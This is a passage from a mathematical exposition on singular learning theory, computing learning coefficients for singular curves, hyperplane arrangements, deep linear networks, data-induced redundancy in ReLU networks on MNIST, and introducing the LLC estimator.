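With two parameters x and y, we can make any curve f(x, y) = 0 the optimal set by taking K = f(x, y)². The table gives the values at the origin for five curves. Everywhere else on these curves, λ is 1/2 and m is 1. The last column gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n for n = 1,000,000 examples.

| Optimal set near the origin | f | λ | m | Nats at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
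| Smooth curve | y | 1/2 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Two crossing lines | xy | 1/2 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Cusp | y² − x³ | 5/12 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Two tangent branches | y² − x⁴ | 3/8 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Three lines through a point | xy(x − y) | 1/3 | 1 | 4.6 |

The region K ≤ ε is a thin strip around the curve, and λ depends on how the strip widens towards the origin. The strip is about √ε wide around a single smooth branch. If another branch is a distance s away, f is roughly s times the distance from the first branch, so the strip widens to about √ε/s.

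For two crossing lines, s is proportional to the distance x from the crossing. This adds a logarithm but leaves λ at 1/2, as in the earlier calculation for (xy)². For the tangent branches y = x² and y = −x², the gap is proportional to x², and most of the area lies close to the origin. The strips merge where their width √ε/x² equals the gap x², at x = ε^(1/8). Integrating √ε/x² outwards from there gives about √ε/ε^(1/8) = ε^(3/8), so λ = 3/8.

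The same calculation works whenever the gap grows as x^q with q > 1, and gives

λ = 1/4 + 1/(4q).

The two arms of the cusp are y = x^(3/2) and y = −x^(3/2), so q = 3/2 and λ = 5/12. As q increases, the branches touch more closely and λ falls toward 1/4, its value for K = y⁴, where the two branches coincide.

Three lines that cross at one point lower λ even though no two of them are tangent. At distance x from the crossing point, each line is at a distance proportional to x from the other two, so the strip around it where the loss is below ε has width proportional to √ε/x². The strips merge at about x = ε^(1/6). The total area is about ε^(1/3), so λ is 1/3. With d ≥ 2 lines through the point, λ is 1/d.

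Algebraic geometers have tabulated many such values as thresholds of f, which are twice the λ of f². *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) covers every curve with a single branch at the point. If the branch is y^p = x^q, where 1 < p < q and p and q have no common factor, the threshold is 1/p + 1/q. For y³ = x⁴, the threshold is 7/12, so λ = 7/24.

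Most published tables use complex numbers, and a complex threshold can be lower than the real one that matters for learning. The function x² + y² + z² has complex threshold 1 but real threshold 3/2, because its only real zero is the origin. Jaudon notes that the real threshold is never lower than the complex one, so complex results still give lower bounds on λ. *Log canonical thresholds of high multiplicity reduced plane curves* (Paemurru and Viswanathan, 2023) quotes the theorem that a curve of degree d with no repeated part has a complex threshold of at least 2/d, with equality only for d lines through one point. If f defines such a curve and d ≥ 2, then K = f² has λ ≥ 1/d. At the other extreme, *Measuring Singularities with Frobenius* (2013) points out that many singular points have threshold 1, the same as a smooth point.

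Ignoring constants, the logarithm from a plain crossing gives two lines a lower penalty than three lines through a point until n reaches about 24 million, and a lower penalty than two tangent branches until n reaches about 200 billion.

### Why λ is never higher at a crossing

Suppose several branches meet at a point w₀. Any ball around w₀ contains points of every branch, and each of those points has a smaller ball around it that lies inside the larger one. The larger ball has at least as much volume with K ≤ ε as the smaller one, so its exponent can't be higher. The LLC at w₀ is therefore at most the LLC at nearby points on each branch. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) list this property, called lower semicontinuity, among the basic properties of λ in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*.

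The LLC at a crossing often equals the lower of the LLCs on the two branches. For K = x²y⁴, the LLC away from the origin is 1/2 on the line x = 0 and 1/4 on the line y = 0. At the origin, where the lines cross, it is also 1/4.

### How many branches a point can hold

With more parameters, branches can cross in more ways without lowering λ. In *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds*, Kosta and Windisch (2024) derive formulas for λ and m when f is a product of linear functions, so that the optimal set of f² is a union of hyperplanes.

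λ depends on how many hyperplanes share an intersection. Suppose s of them contain a subspace of codimension c. Within a distance δ of that subspace, f is at most about δ^s, and this region has volume about δ^c. Setting δ^s = √ε gives a volume of about ε^(c/(2s)). λ is the smallest value of c/(2s) over all the intersections, counting each single hyperplane as an intersection. So crossings lower λ only if the number of hyperplanes containing some intersection exceeds its codimension.

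In three dimensions, the planes x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0 meet at a point of codimension 3, and λ remains 1/2 while m rises to 3. Adding a fourth plane through the same point, in general position, lowers λ to 3/8. Three planes that share a line give λ = 1/3, the same value as three lines through a point in the plane.

Branches of lower dimension can crowd each other even when they point in independent directions. For

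K = x²y² + y²z² + z²x²,

the optimal set consists of the three coordinate axes. At a typical point of an axis, K rises quadratically in the other two directions, so the LLC is 1. At the origin, the cube with sides of about ε^(1/4) already satisfies K ≤ ε up to a constant factor. Its volume is about ε^(3/4), and the LLC drops to 3/4. Any two of the axes alone would leave it at 1: K = x²y² + z², for instance, has two axes as its optimal set, with λ = 1 and m = 2.

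### Deep linear networks

In a deep linear network, which multiplies matrices W₁, …, W_N, many branches of the optimal set can meet at one point. K is comparable to the squared distance between the product of these matrices and a target matrix B. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published the exact λ for every depth and width, and *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* restates it.

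Let the layers have widths d₀, …, d_N and let B have rank r. Subtract r from each width and sort the results in increasing order as Δ₀, …, Δ_N. Let ℓ be the largest index for which Δ₀ + … + Δ_ℓ ≥ ℓ·Δ_ℓ, and let S be that sum. Finally, let a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Then

λ = r(d₀ + d_N − r)/2 + ½ Σ ΔᵢΔⱼ − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ)

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1

where the sum runs over all pairs i < j ≤ ℓ. The first term of λ is half the dimension of the set of matrices of rank r. The remaining terms give the λ of a smaller network, with every width reduced by r, whose target is zero.

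Two 10×10 layers have 200 parameters, so d/2 is 100. The formula gives λ = 50 for a target of full rank, 42 for rank 2 and 37.5 for a target of zero.

If the target has full rank, both matrices must be invertible. Changes of basis between them give 100 flat directions, and K is quadratic in the other 100, so λ is 50.

If the target is zero, the optimal set is {W₂W₁ = 0}, and the two matrices can share the work in different ways. Suppose W₁ has rank s. The 10×10 matrices of rank s form a set of dimension s(20 − s). W₂ must then send the s-dimensional range of W₁ to zero, which leaves 10(10 − s) free entries. The solutions of this kind have dimension

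s(20 − s) + 10(10 − s) = 100 + 10s − s²,

and codimension 100 − 10s + s². Each s from 0 to 10 gives one component of the optimal set, eleven in all.

| Rank of W₁ | Rank of W₂ | Codimension | LLC at a typical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 10 or 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 or 9 | 9 or 1 | 91 | 45.5 |
| 2 or 8 | 8 or 2 | 84 | 42 |
| 3 or 7 | 7 or 3 | 79 | 39.5 |
| 4 or 6 | 6 or 4 | 76 | 38 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 37.5 |

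The largest component has s = 5 and dimension 125, and half its codimension is 37.5, which agrees with Aoyagi's formula. At a typical point of any component, the optimal set is smooth and the Jacobian rank equals the codimension, so K is quadratic in every direction leading off the set. The drop from 50 to 37.5 therefore comes from the zero matrix having a larger set of factorisations than an invertible one, not from crossings.

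All eleven components meet at the origin, where both matrices are zero. The Jacobian has rank 0 there, so Lin's bound allows an LLC of up to 50, but the actual value is again 37.5. Multiplying both matrices by a small number t multiplies K by t⁴ and doesn't affect the LLC, so every solution has a copy with the same LLC arbitrarily close to the origin. By the argument about nested balls, the LLC at the origin is at most 37.5. It can't be lower, because 37.5 is the global minimum. Aoyagi's formula gives a = ℓ = 2 and m = 1 here, although Hitchcock and Hoogland describe points like this one as having a multiplicity above one. The multiplicity does rise to 2 for two 9×9 layers, where the components with s = 4 and s = 5 tie for the largest.

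Eleven components can thus meet at a point without lowering λ, although three axes are enough to lower it in the earlier example. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that this is typical of deep linear networks. They worked out the codimension of the optimal set for every depth and width, compared it with Aoyagi's formula for λ, and found that λ is always half the codimension, so they call these networks "mildly singular". They also expected the rule to hold locally. Hitchcock and Hoogland state a local version for layers of equal width, in which the LLC at any optimal parameter is half the smallest codimension among the components containing that parameter.

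For other models, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ, as the two-coin example showed. When the optimal set consists of two tangent curves, λ is 3/8, while half the codimension is 1/2. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that linear networks therefore do not show how degenerate other networks can be.

When the target is zero, the order of the widths does not affect λ. A network with widths 10, 5 and 10 has 100 parameters and one with widths 10, 10 and 5 has 150, but both have λ = 22. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call this surprising, because reordering the widths changes the number of components and most of their codimensions. Their proof uses topology, and they expect a purely algebraic one exists.

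The formula also applies to the attention head discussed earlier, whose query and key matrices have 64 dimensions although the true scores need only 32. The product of these matrices is a linear network with widths 768, 64 and 768 and a target of rank 32. If K is quadratic in the product, the two matrices contribute 35,712 to λ, just below the upper bound of 35,840.

### Depth in linear networks

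Adding layers to a linear network adds parameters but no new functions, and it can lower λ. For 10×10 layers and a target of zero, λ is 50 with one layer, 37.5 with two, 33.5 with three, 30 with five and 27.5 with ten. Beyond ten layers it stays at 27.5, while d/2 grows by 50 with each layer. For a target of full rank, λ is 50 at every depth.

Past ten layers, added depth mainly affects the multiplicity m. With 20 layers, λ is still 27.5 but m is 101. At a million examples, λ log n is 380 nats and (m − 1) log log n is 263 nats, so the second term offsets more than two thirds of the first. The constants the expansion omits may be of similar size, so λ alone is a poor guide to the free energy of such a network.

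Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi restate Aoyagi's formula for the multiplicity without the final +1, but the +1 is needed. For a network of width one with a target of zero, K = (w₁w₂···w_N)², and the rule for products gives m = N. Aoyagi's formula also gives N, while the restated one gives N − 1.

### Singular points in the space of functions

The set of functions that a network can compute can also have crossings and cusps. These are different from the singular points of the optimal set, which lies in parameter space and contains the settings that compute one particular function.

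Two models, each with a single parameter t, show the difference. Each computes A(t)·φ₁(x) + B(t)·φ₂(x), where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed, independent functions, so the functions it can compute form a curve in the (A, B) plane. The true function is zero in both cases.

- **A = t² − 1, B = t³ − t.** The curve passes through zero twice, at t = 1 and t = −1, and crosses itself there. Near either value of t, K rises quadratically. λ is 1/2, as it is for any other function on the curve.
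- **A = t², B = t³.** The curve has a cusp at zero. Both derivatives vanish at t = 0, K rises as t⁴, and λ is 1/4.

Near t = 1, the parametrisation passes through zero only once, so the crossing can't affect the LLC there. At the cusp, by contrast, the derivative of the parametrisation is zero. Graziani proves that polynomial networks follow the same pattern, with λ and m keeping their usual values where function space crosses itself, unless the Jacobian loses rank at one of the optimal parameters.

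The function with several separate solutions mentioned under permutations is a crossing of this kind. *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* studies a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units, two outputs and the activation z². The function in question has the outputs (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². The second hidden layer squares two quadratic expressions, and the last layer combines the squares. Because

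(x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + (2xy)²,

any two of these three squares are enough to produce both outputs. The network can build x² + y² and x² − y² from the squares x² and y². It can build x² + y² and 2xy from (x + y)² and (x − y)². The remaining pair, x² − y² and 2xy, requires complex weights, so a network with real weights has two unrelated solutions, not counting permutations and rescalings.

Function space has eight dimensions here, and the first-order changes available at each solution also span eight. Together, the changes at the two solutions span nine dimensions, so two sheets of function space cross at this function. Neither solution has an idle or duplicated unit, and the Jacobian has full rank at both, so the crossing can't be detected from the weights, and λ keeps its usual value of 4.

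The paper finds crossings of this type in nineteen architectures. For most of them, Graziani has shown only that λ is no higher than usual, because the full list of solutions is unknown. The construction depends on squares, because the polynomial version of Fermat's last theorem rules out an identity like the one above for powers of three or more.

Function space can also be smooth where λ is low, as it is for the network b·(ax)^k when the true function is zero. Two 10×10 linear layers can produce every 10×10 matrix, so their function space is a flat 100-dimensional space with no special points, yet λ varies from 37.5 to 50 depending on the rank of the target. The shape of function space is therefore not enough to find λ, and one also has to look at how the parameters map to functions.

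### An exact algorithm for two parameters

For a model with two parameters and a polynomial K, the algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* handles every kind of crossing and contact. It uses the Newton polygon, which is the convex hull of everything above and to the right of the points (α, β) for which x^α·y^β is a term in K. The diagonal α = β enters this region at a point (δ, δ), and in suitable coordinates, λ = 1/δ.

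For the cusp, K = y⁴ − 2x³y² + x⁶. The exponents of its terms give the points (0, 4), (3, 2) and (6, 0), which lie on one line. The diagonal meets this line at δ = 12/5, so λ = 5/12.

The polygon can also give the wrong λ when the coordinates are poorly chosen. For the earlier example (x + y)² + y⁴, the polygon's lower edge runs from (2, 0) to (0, 2), which gives δ = 1 and λ = 1. The algorithm detects the error from the terms on that edge, x² + 2xy + y². They equal (x + y)², which has a root of multiplicity 2, greater than δ. Substituting u = x + y turns the line x + y = 0 into an axis and gives the correct value, λ = 3/4.

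Sometimes the substitutions never end. For example, K = (y − xy − x)² is zero along the smooth curve y = x + x² + x³ + …, and each substitution removes only one term of the series. The underlying method, which Alexander Varchenko introduced in 1976, never finishes on such cases. The new algorithm stops because the series for two distinct branches must differ within a limited number of terms. If K has degree d_x in x and d_y in y, fewer than (d_y + ½)·d_x steps are enough. If a repeated root remains at that point, λ is one over its multiplicity, so λ = 1/2 in this example.

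The paper applies the algorithm to networks with the activation z^k that use one 2×2 weight matrix in every layer. The matrix has rows (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁²) and (θ₁², θ₂²), so the model has two parameters at any depth. The target is zero. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, with k = 2, the exact values are:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/28 | 1/20 | 3/124 |

All the values the paper computes, for k from 2 to 4, fit the formula λ = 3/(4q), where q = 1 + k + … + k^(L−1) for L layers. The paper presents this as an observed pattern, but a scaling argument explains it. Multiplying the weight matrix by t multiplies the output by t^q, and near the origin the output vanishes only if the whole matrix is zero. K for L layers is therefore comparable to the qth power of K for one layer, and taking a qth power divides λ by q.

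The activation alone can lower λ with depth nearly as much as repeating the same weights in every layer, which is the explanation the paper suggests. In a width-one network with a separate weight in each layer, the first weight enters the output with the power k^(L−1), so for a target of zero the rule for products gives λ = 1/(2k^(L−1)). With five layers and k = 2, λ is 1/32, not far above the 3/124 for repeated weights. In both networks the low value also depends on the target. If the target is any nonzero function that the width-one network can represent, λ is 1/2 at every depth.

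## Redundancy that depends on the data

K(w) is an average over inputs, so a weight change that alters the model's output only on inputs that never occur leaves K(w) unchanged. The learning coefficient λ therefore depends on the data as well as the model. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, pixels that are blank in every image lower λ far more than ReLU rescalings do.

### How the inputs affect the coefficient

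Let f_w(x) be the network's output at parameter w and f*(x) the true function, so that K(w) is half the average of |f_w(x) − f*(x)|² over the inputs. *Patterning* (2026) notes that changing the data distribution changes the LLC at each minimum. When the model can reproduce f* exactly, only some changes have this effect. If the new input density is everywhere within a factor of ten of the old one, the new K is within a factor of ten of the old K, so λ and m stay the same. Making some digits more common than others only changes the constant c.

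Removing some inputs can lower λ. It can never raise λ, because the new K, averaged over the remaining inputs, is at most a constant times the old K.

### Inputs confined to a subspace

An input coordinate that is always zero leaves its weights free, as in the earlier model a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. Two pixels that are always equal also free one direction per first-layer unit, because only the sum of their two weights matters. A pixel with a constant nonzero value does the same, because the unit's bias can offset any change in its weight. In general, if the input vectors, each with a constant 1 appended to represent the bias, span only s of their N + 1 dimensions, each first-layer unit has N + 1 − s free directions.

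K doesn't change along these directions, however far the weights move. K is the same function as for a network with fewer inputs, so λ is the same too. Each direction freed this way lowers λ by exactly 1/2 if K is quadratic in it when the input varies. Redundancy from the data therefore doesn't have to involve higher-order directions or crossings. If a first-layer unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights are already free, so a blank pixel doesn't lower λ any further through that unit.

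MNIST images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. According to *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019), 65 of them are zero in all 70,000 images. In the 784-512-512-10 network from earlier, this frees

65 × 512 = 33,280

weights, or 5% of the 669,706 parameters. That is more than thirty times the 1,024 rescaling directions. If the true function needs the whole network and there is no other redundancy, λ falls from 334,341 to 317,701.

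λ would fall less for the same network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) reports that MNIST has significantly more pixels than Fashion-MNIST that never change, or change in only a few training images. The pixels that change in a few images don't lower λ, because K still rises quadratically in their weights. It rises less steeply, but this affects only c.

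The same distinction applies to inputs with low variance. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) studies a ReLU network with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and 410,880 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 images. In this data, 100 input directions account for 90% of the variance. The paper compares the network with a linear one that has the same weights, treating the other 2,972 input directions as having no variance. In the linear network, the architecture produces 383,232 free directions and the low-variance inputs add only 26,748.

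The data seem a minor source of redundancy here because Kühn and Rosenow first count the symmetries of the linear network, whose architecture already accounts for most of the directions that the data could free. The ReLU network has only 256 exact rescalings. If the 2,972 input directions had no variance, 2,972 × 128 = 380,416 of its first-layer weights would be free, or 93% of the total. In the actual data, the variance is small but not zero, so these input directions do not lower λ.

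### ReLU units that never switch on

The regional symmetries described earlier include units that are off for every possible input, so small changes to any of their parameters don't affect the network's output. Since λ depends only on inputs that occur, the same freedom lowers λ even if a unit is off only throughout the data. A unit in the second hidden layer of the MNIST network has 523 parameters (512 incoming weights, 10 outgoing weights and a bias). The ordinary rescaling already makes one direction flat when the unit is in use. If K was quadratic in the other 522 directions, λ is lower by 261 when the unit is off.

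*Why Learning of Large-Scale Neural Networks Behaves Like Convex Optimization* (2019) points out that the gradient is zero for all the weights of a unit that is inactive on every training input, so gradient descent cannot reactivate it. This is strictly true only in the first hidden layer, because in later layers changes to earlier weights can alter the unit's inputs and make it active again.

### ReLU units that are always on

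A unit that is on for every input in the data acts as a linear unit. A change of basis can mix the q always-on units of a layer, as with the linear units among the regional symmetries. Their biases can also shift if the next layer's biases compensate. If the weights have full rank, these changes give q² + q flat directions, of which q are the ordinary rescalings.

If all 512 units in the second hidden layer are always on, the last two layers act as a single linear layer with 10 × 512 weights and 10 biases. There are 512² + 512 = 262,656 flat directions, as many as there are parameters feeding the second hidden layer, so adding a linear layer of this kind doesn't raise λ.

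The weight matrices around always-on units form a deep linear network. If these matrices have less than full rank, higher-order directions can also appear, and Aoyagi's formula gives the resulting learning coefficient λ.

*Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) uses both kinds of unit, always off and always on, to bound the free energy of a network that is wider and deeper than necessary. Negative weights and biases switch off the surplus units. In surplus layers, the needed units copy their inputs, with positive biases added to keep them on, and the last layer subtracts the total of these biases. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, the coefficient of log n in the free energy is at most half the number of parameters in the network that generated the data.

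Suppose a 784-32-32-10 network generated the data. It has 26,506 parameters, so the learning coefficient λ of the 784-512-512-10 network is at most half that number, 13,253. A surplus tanh unit always adds something to λ, but a surplus ReLU unit adds nothing if it outputs zero throughout an open region of its weights.

The bound is higher if inputs can be any real numbers, because a first-layer unit with nonzero incoming weights then switches on for some inputs. The 480 surplus first-layer units must therefore have zero weights into the 32 needed units of the next layer. These 32 × 480 weights raise the bound by half their number, or 7,680, to 20,933. The increase comes only from the wider range of inputs, since the networks and the true function are the same in both cases.

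### Hidden activations confined to a subspace

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the argument about inputs to hidden layers. Let f₁, …, f_d be the activations of one layer, and suppose that

Σ c_j·f_j(x) = 0 for every input x in the data.

Adding any multiple of the numbers c_j to the weights entering a unit of the next layer leaves that unit's weighted sum unchanged. If the next layer has d′ units, each independent relation of this kind gives d′ flat directions and, in ordinary cases, lowers λ by d′/2. Bushnaq and colleagues call 2λ the effective parameter count, so each relation lowers that count by d′.

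For example, the first hidden layer of the MNIST network has 512 activations, plus the constant 1 for the bias. If together they span only 200 dimensions, there are 313 linear relations among them, which give 313 × 512 = 160,256 flat directions, or 24% of all parameters. The simplest relation involves a single unit that is always off, so its activation is always zero.

A similar relation can hold among the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to a layer's weighted sums. If the layer receives d″ activations, each such relation adds d″ zero eigenvalues to the Hessian. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that these directions may not be flat, because moving along them can change the derivatives. For example, the derivatives for the duplicate tanh units discussed earlier are in the fixed ratio a₁ : a₂, but K rises as the fourth power of the separation between the units.

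### Higher-order directions caused by the data

In that example, the fourth power comes from the network and the true function. Limiting the data can also turn a quadratic direction into a higher-order one. Take a recurrent model that reads a sequence x₁, …, x_T and updates an internal state by

h_t = x_t + w·h_(t−1)

starting from zero. Its output is the final state, x_T + w·x_(T−1) + w²·x_(T−2) + …. Let the true function be x_T alone, so that w = 0 is optimal, and let the inputs that vary be independent with mean zero and variance one.

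| Data | K near w = 0 | λ |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs vary | w²/2 | 1/2 |
| x_(T−1) is always zero, the others vary | w⁴/2 | 1/4 |
| Only x_T varies, the others are zero | 0 | 0 |

The model uses w repeatedly, so w affects the output at several orders. Fixing x_(T−1) at zero removes the first-order effect and leaves the second-order one. Fixing all the earlier inputs at zero makes the w direction flat, because w then has no effect on the output.

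*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) gives a way to find the order without computing K. Along a direction that adds 1/(2k) to λ, the Fisher information falls as the distance to a smooth optimal set raised to the power 2(k − 1). In the second row of the table, the derivative of the output with respect to w is about 2w·x_(T−2), so the Fisher information is about 4w², which gives k = 2 and λ = 1/4.

### Units that switch on and off together

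Bushnaq and colleagues call ReLU units synchronized if they are on for exactly the same inputs in the data. Such a group acts as a linear layer whenever it is on. An invertible matrix without negative entries can mix the units in the group, because a positive combination of positive sums stays positive and a positive combination of negative sums stays negative. The outgoing weights can then undo the mixing. If the units form groups S₁, S₂, …, the number of flat directions is

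Σ |S_a|²

where |S_a| is the number of units in group a. A group with only one unit contributes one direction, its ordinary rescaling.

For example, suppose every input lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. Two ReLU units have kinks at −1/2 and 1/2, and both are off for all the negative inputs and on for all the positive ones. Each unit has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight, which makes six parameters. On these inputs, small changes to the parameters affect only the slope and intercept of the units' combined output on the positive side. Four directions are therefore flat, as the formula predicts, and λ is 1. If the inputs filled the whole interval from −2 to 2, they would cover both kinks. Only the two rescalings would then be flat, and λ would be 2.

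The gap in the inputs is essential here. When inputs fill the whole input space, two first-layer units are synchronized only if the weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's.

The sum Σ |S_a|² assumes that the weighted sums in each group are linearly independent over the data. If they aren't, some of the directions already appear in the count for dependent activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace the formula with

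Σ s_a²

where s_a is the number of dimensions that the weighted sums in group a span. This version can undercount. If one unit is an exact multiple of another, s_a is 1, yet each unit can still be rescaled separately.

Attention heads have a similar redundancy. If two heads in a layer always attend to the same tokens, their value and output matrices can be mixed across the heads without changing the layer's output. For heads of dimension 64 with full-rank matrices, Bushnaq and colleagues' count gives 2 × 64² = 8,192 additional flat directions, which lower λ by 4,096 in ordinary cases.

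Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that exact synchronization is probably rare in real networks. When units differ on a few inputs, the loss has a small curvature in the mixing directions, so the exact λ does not fall by the full amount.

### The training sample and the population

λ refers to the population, the distribution that the data come from. Hitchcock and Hoogland stress this for the LLC, which depends on the population loss even though the posterior uses the loss on the sample. Bushnaq and colleagues instead measure how far the outputs on the training set move from those of the trained network. Their formulas therefore count directions that are free on the training set, and new inputs may remove some of that freedom.

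A finite sample can leave many parameter directions free, whatever the images look like. With n images and ten outputs, the Jacobian rank measured on the sample is at most 10n, or 600,000 for 60,000 training images. The MNIST network has 668,682 parameter directions besides the rescalings, so at least 68,682 of them have no first-order effect on any training output. With 10,000 images, the number is at least 568,682. This part of the redundancy disappears as the sample grows and doesn't lower λ.

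The count of blank MNIST pixels also comes from a sample, although a fairly large one. If a pixel were lit in more than about one image in 23,000, there would be at least a 95% chance of seeing it lit among 70,000 independent images. A pixel that is blank in all 70,000 could still be lit more rarely than that, and its 512 weights would then count in full and add 256 to λ.

With limited data, a Bayesian learner could hardly distinguish a rarely used weight from a redundant one. Suppose a pixel is lit in one image per million, and changing one of its weights by 1 changes the output by 1 on that image. This raises K, which is averaged over all images, by only 5 × 10⁻⁷. The data do not constrain the weight to within about 1 until n is around two million, even though the weight contributes to λ as an ordinary quadratic direction.

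To describe such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues define a learning coefficient at a chosen tolerance,

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

without taking ε to zero. Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small constant c. For larger ε, the fourth power dominates and λ(ε) is about 1/4. For very small ε, the quadratic term dominates and λ(ε) approaches 1/2. The paper puts the change near ε = c^(1/4), but the two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴, so it happens near ε = c⁴.

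LLC estimates have a limited resolution of this kind. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, break the distribution of text into patterns of different strengths that link a context to what follows it. They prove, under certain assumptions, that LLC estimates are insensitive to patterns weaker than a threshold. An estimate therefore describes an effective distribution without those patterns. The inverse temperature used in sampling determines how much detail remains.

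Parameter directions that don't affect the network's outputs on the training data can still affect its outputs on new inputs. If a pixel is blank in every training image, the weights attached to it have zero gradient, so without weight decay they keep their random initial values. A new image with that pixel lit would disturb the network's output. Bushnaq and colleagues note that weight decay shrinks these weights, so the pixel no longer affects the output. With or without this shrinkage, the network has the same outputs on the original data and the same λ.

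### Symmetries in the data

Data can also have a symmetry, meaning that some transformation g of the input leaves the correct answer unchanged. This creates a parameter redundancy only if the network can absorb the transformation, so that changing its weights has the same effect as transforming its input. Suppose w is optimal and another parameter w′ satisfies f_w′(x) = f_w(gx) for every x. If both x and gx occur in the data, then

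f_w′(x) = f_w(gx) = f*(gx) = f*(x)

and w′ is optimal too.

This redundancy can lower λ for one true function and not for another, even in a model with two parameters. Suppose the model rotates the input (x, y) by an angle φ to get (u, v) and outputs u² + θv². If the true function has θ = 2, its contour lines are ellipses, and the data determine both their angle and their shape. K is then quadratic in both parameters, and λ = 1. If the true function has θ = 1, it is x² + y², which doesn't change under rotation. K is then (θ − 1)² times a bounded factor, so φ has no effect on K at θ = 1, and λ = 1/2. The model θ₁x² + θ₂y² has no parameter that rotates the input, and its λ is 1 for both functions.

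A symmetry that the parameters can absorb creates redundancy only if w′ differs from w. For example, the data might be points in the plane drawn from an isotropic Gaussian centred at zero, with a model whose only unknown is the centre. Rotating the data has the same effect as rotating the centre, but the true centre is at zero, so rotation doesn't move it. The model is regular and λ = 1.

A similar restriction applies to tanh networks with one hidden layer. Rotating their first-layer weights has the same effect as rotating the input. If the network has no superfluous units and the inputs fill the space, the optimal parameters are isolated, so a continuous rotation that preserves the true function can't move them. The first-layer weights must therefore already be zero in the rotated plane, and the symmetry creates no new flat direction.

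In deeper networks, two parameter settings might compute the same function by different algorithms, only one of which can absorb a symmetry of the data. If absorbing the symmetry gave the setting that uses that algorithm extra flat directions, and all else were equal, that setting would have a lower LLC and a Bayesian learner would favour it. That could explain why trained networks often develop internal structure that reflects symmetries in their data. This is still a conjecture, and there is no general argument that networks can absorb the symmetries of real data. The clearest case where they can is when the inputs are confined to a subspace. Other symmetries might have a similar effect by confining hidden activations to a subspace, but nobody has proved this, and it may well be false.

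*Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) studies symmetries of inputs and parameters together in graph transformers, which process data made of nodes and links. It splits the Fisher information into parts according to the symmetry of the input graph. However, the explicit reduction in the LLC it derives comes from a symmetry of the architecture, the change of basis between query and key matrices.

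## How the contributions can be measured in a trained network

Three numbers help explain why the LLC of a trained network with d parameters is below d/2. The first is g, the number of independent continuous symmetries of the architecture, which follows from the layer sizes. The second is the Jacobian rank r on the data, which researchers compute with linear algebra. The third is the LLC itself, which they estimate by sampling parameters near the trained one.

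### Dividing up the reduction

If λ is the LLC at the trained parameter, then

d/2 − λ = g/2 + (d − g − r)/2 − (λ − r/2).

The term g/2 is the effect of the architecture's symmetries. The term (d − g − r)/2 is what all other directions with no first-order effect on the outputs would contribute if they were flat. These directions come from regional symmetries, idle or duplicate units, or the data. The last term, λ − r/2, corrects for those that are not flat because K still rises along them at higher order.

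For the 784-512-512-10 ReLU network with 65 blank MNIST pixels, the three terms are 512, 16,640 and 0, which lower the learning coefficient by 17,152 in total. For two duplicate tanh units that are both in use, the terms are 0, 1/2 and 1/4, which lower it by 3/4.

The first term is exact if the list of symmetries is complete and the symmetries move the trained parameter in g independent directions. If a symmetry is overlooked, its contribution is only shifted to the second term. The directions can fail to be independent at special points. For example, when two 10×10 linear layers are both zero, the formula attributes 50 to changes of basis, although no change of basis moves that point.

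The second term is exact if the rank is exact. In practice, rounding errors turn zeros into tiny numbers, so one has to choose a cutoff below which values count as zero. The size of the matrix of products between parameter derivatives is another obstacle. For the MNIST network, it has 4.5 × 10¹¹ entries, which take up 1.8 terabytes in single precision. As noted earlier, the MNIST training set is also too small for the measured rank to reach its maximum.

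Computing the rank again on inputs that fill the whole input space separates the data's share from the rest. Call this rank r₀. Then (r₀ − r)/2 comes from the data, and (d − g − r₀)/2 comes from regional symmetries and from idle or duplicate units. In the MNIST example, r₀ is 668,682 and r is 635,402, so the data accounts for the entire 16,640. When causes overlap, the split depends on the order of counting. For example, if an idle unit has a weight from a blank pixel, this procedure counts the free weight under the unit, but starting with the data would count it under the pixel.

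Only the third term requires an estimate of λ. For analytic K, this term is at least zero and, if the symmetry directions are independent, at most (d − g − r)/4, by the earlier bounds of Graziani and Lin. At least half of the second term is therefore a real reduction. For networks with one hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* presents its formula as another reference for judging numerical estimates.

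These measurements assume that the parameter is optimal, which is rarely exactly true after training. Bushnaq and colleagues instead measure changes from the trained network's own outputs, which makes the trained parameter optimal by construction. However, the result then describes parameter redundancy for the function the network learned, which may differ from the true function.

### The LLC estimator

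The estimator of Lau and colleagues measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the parameters wander near the trained solution w*:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

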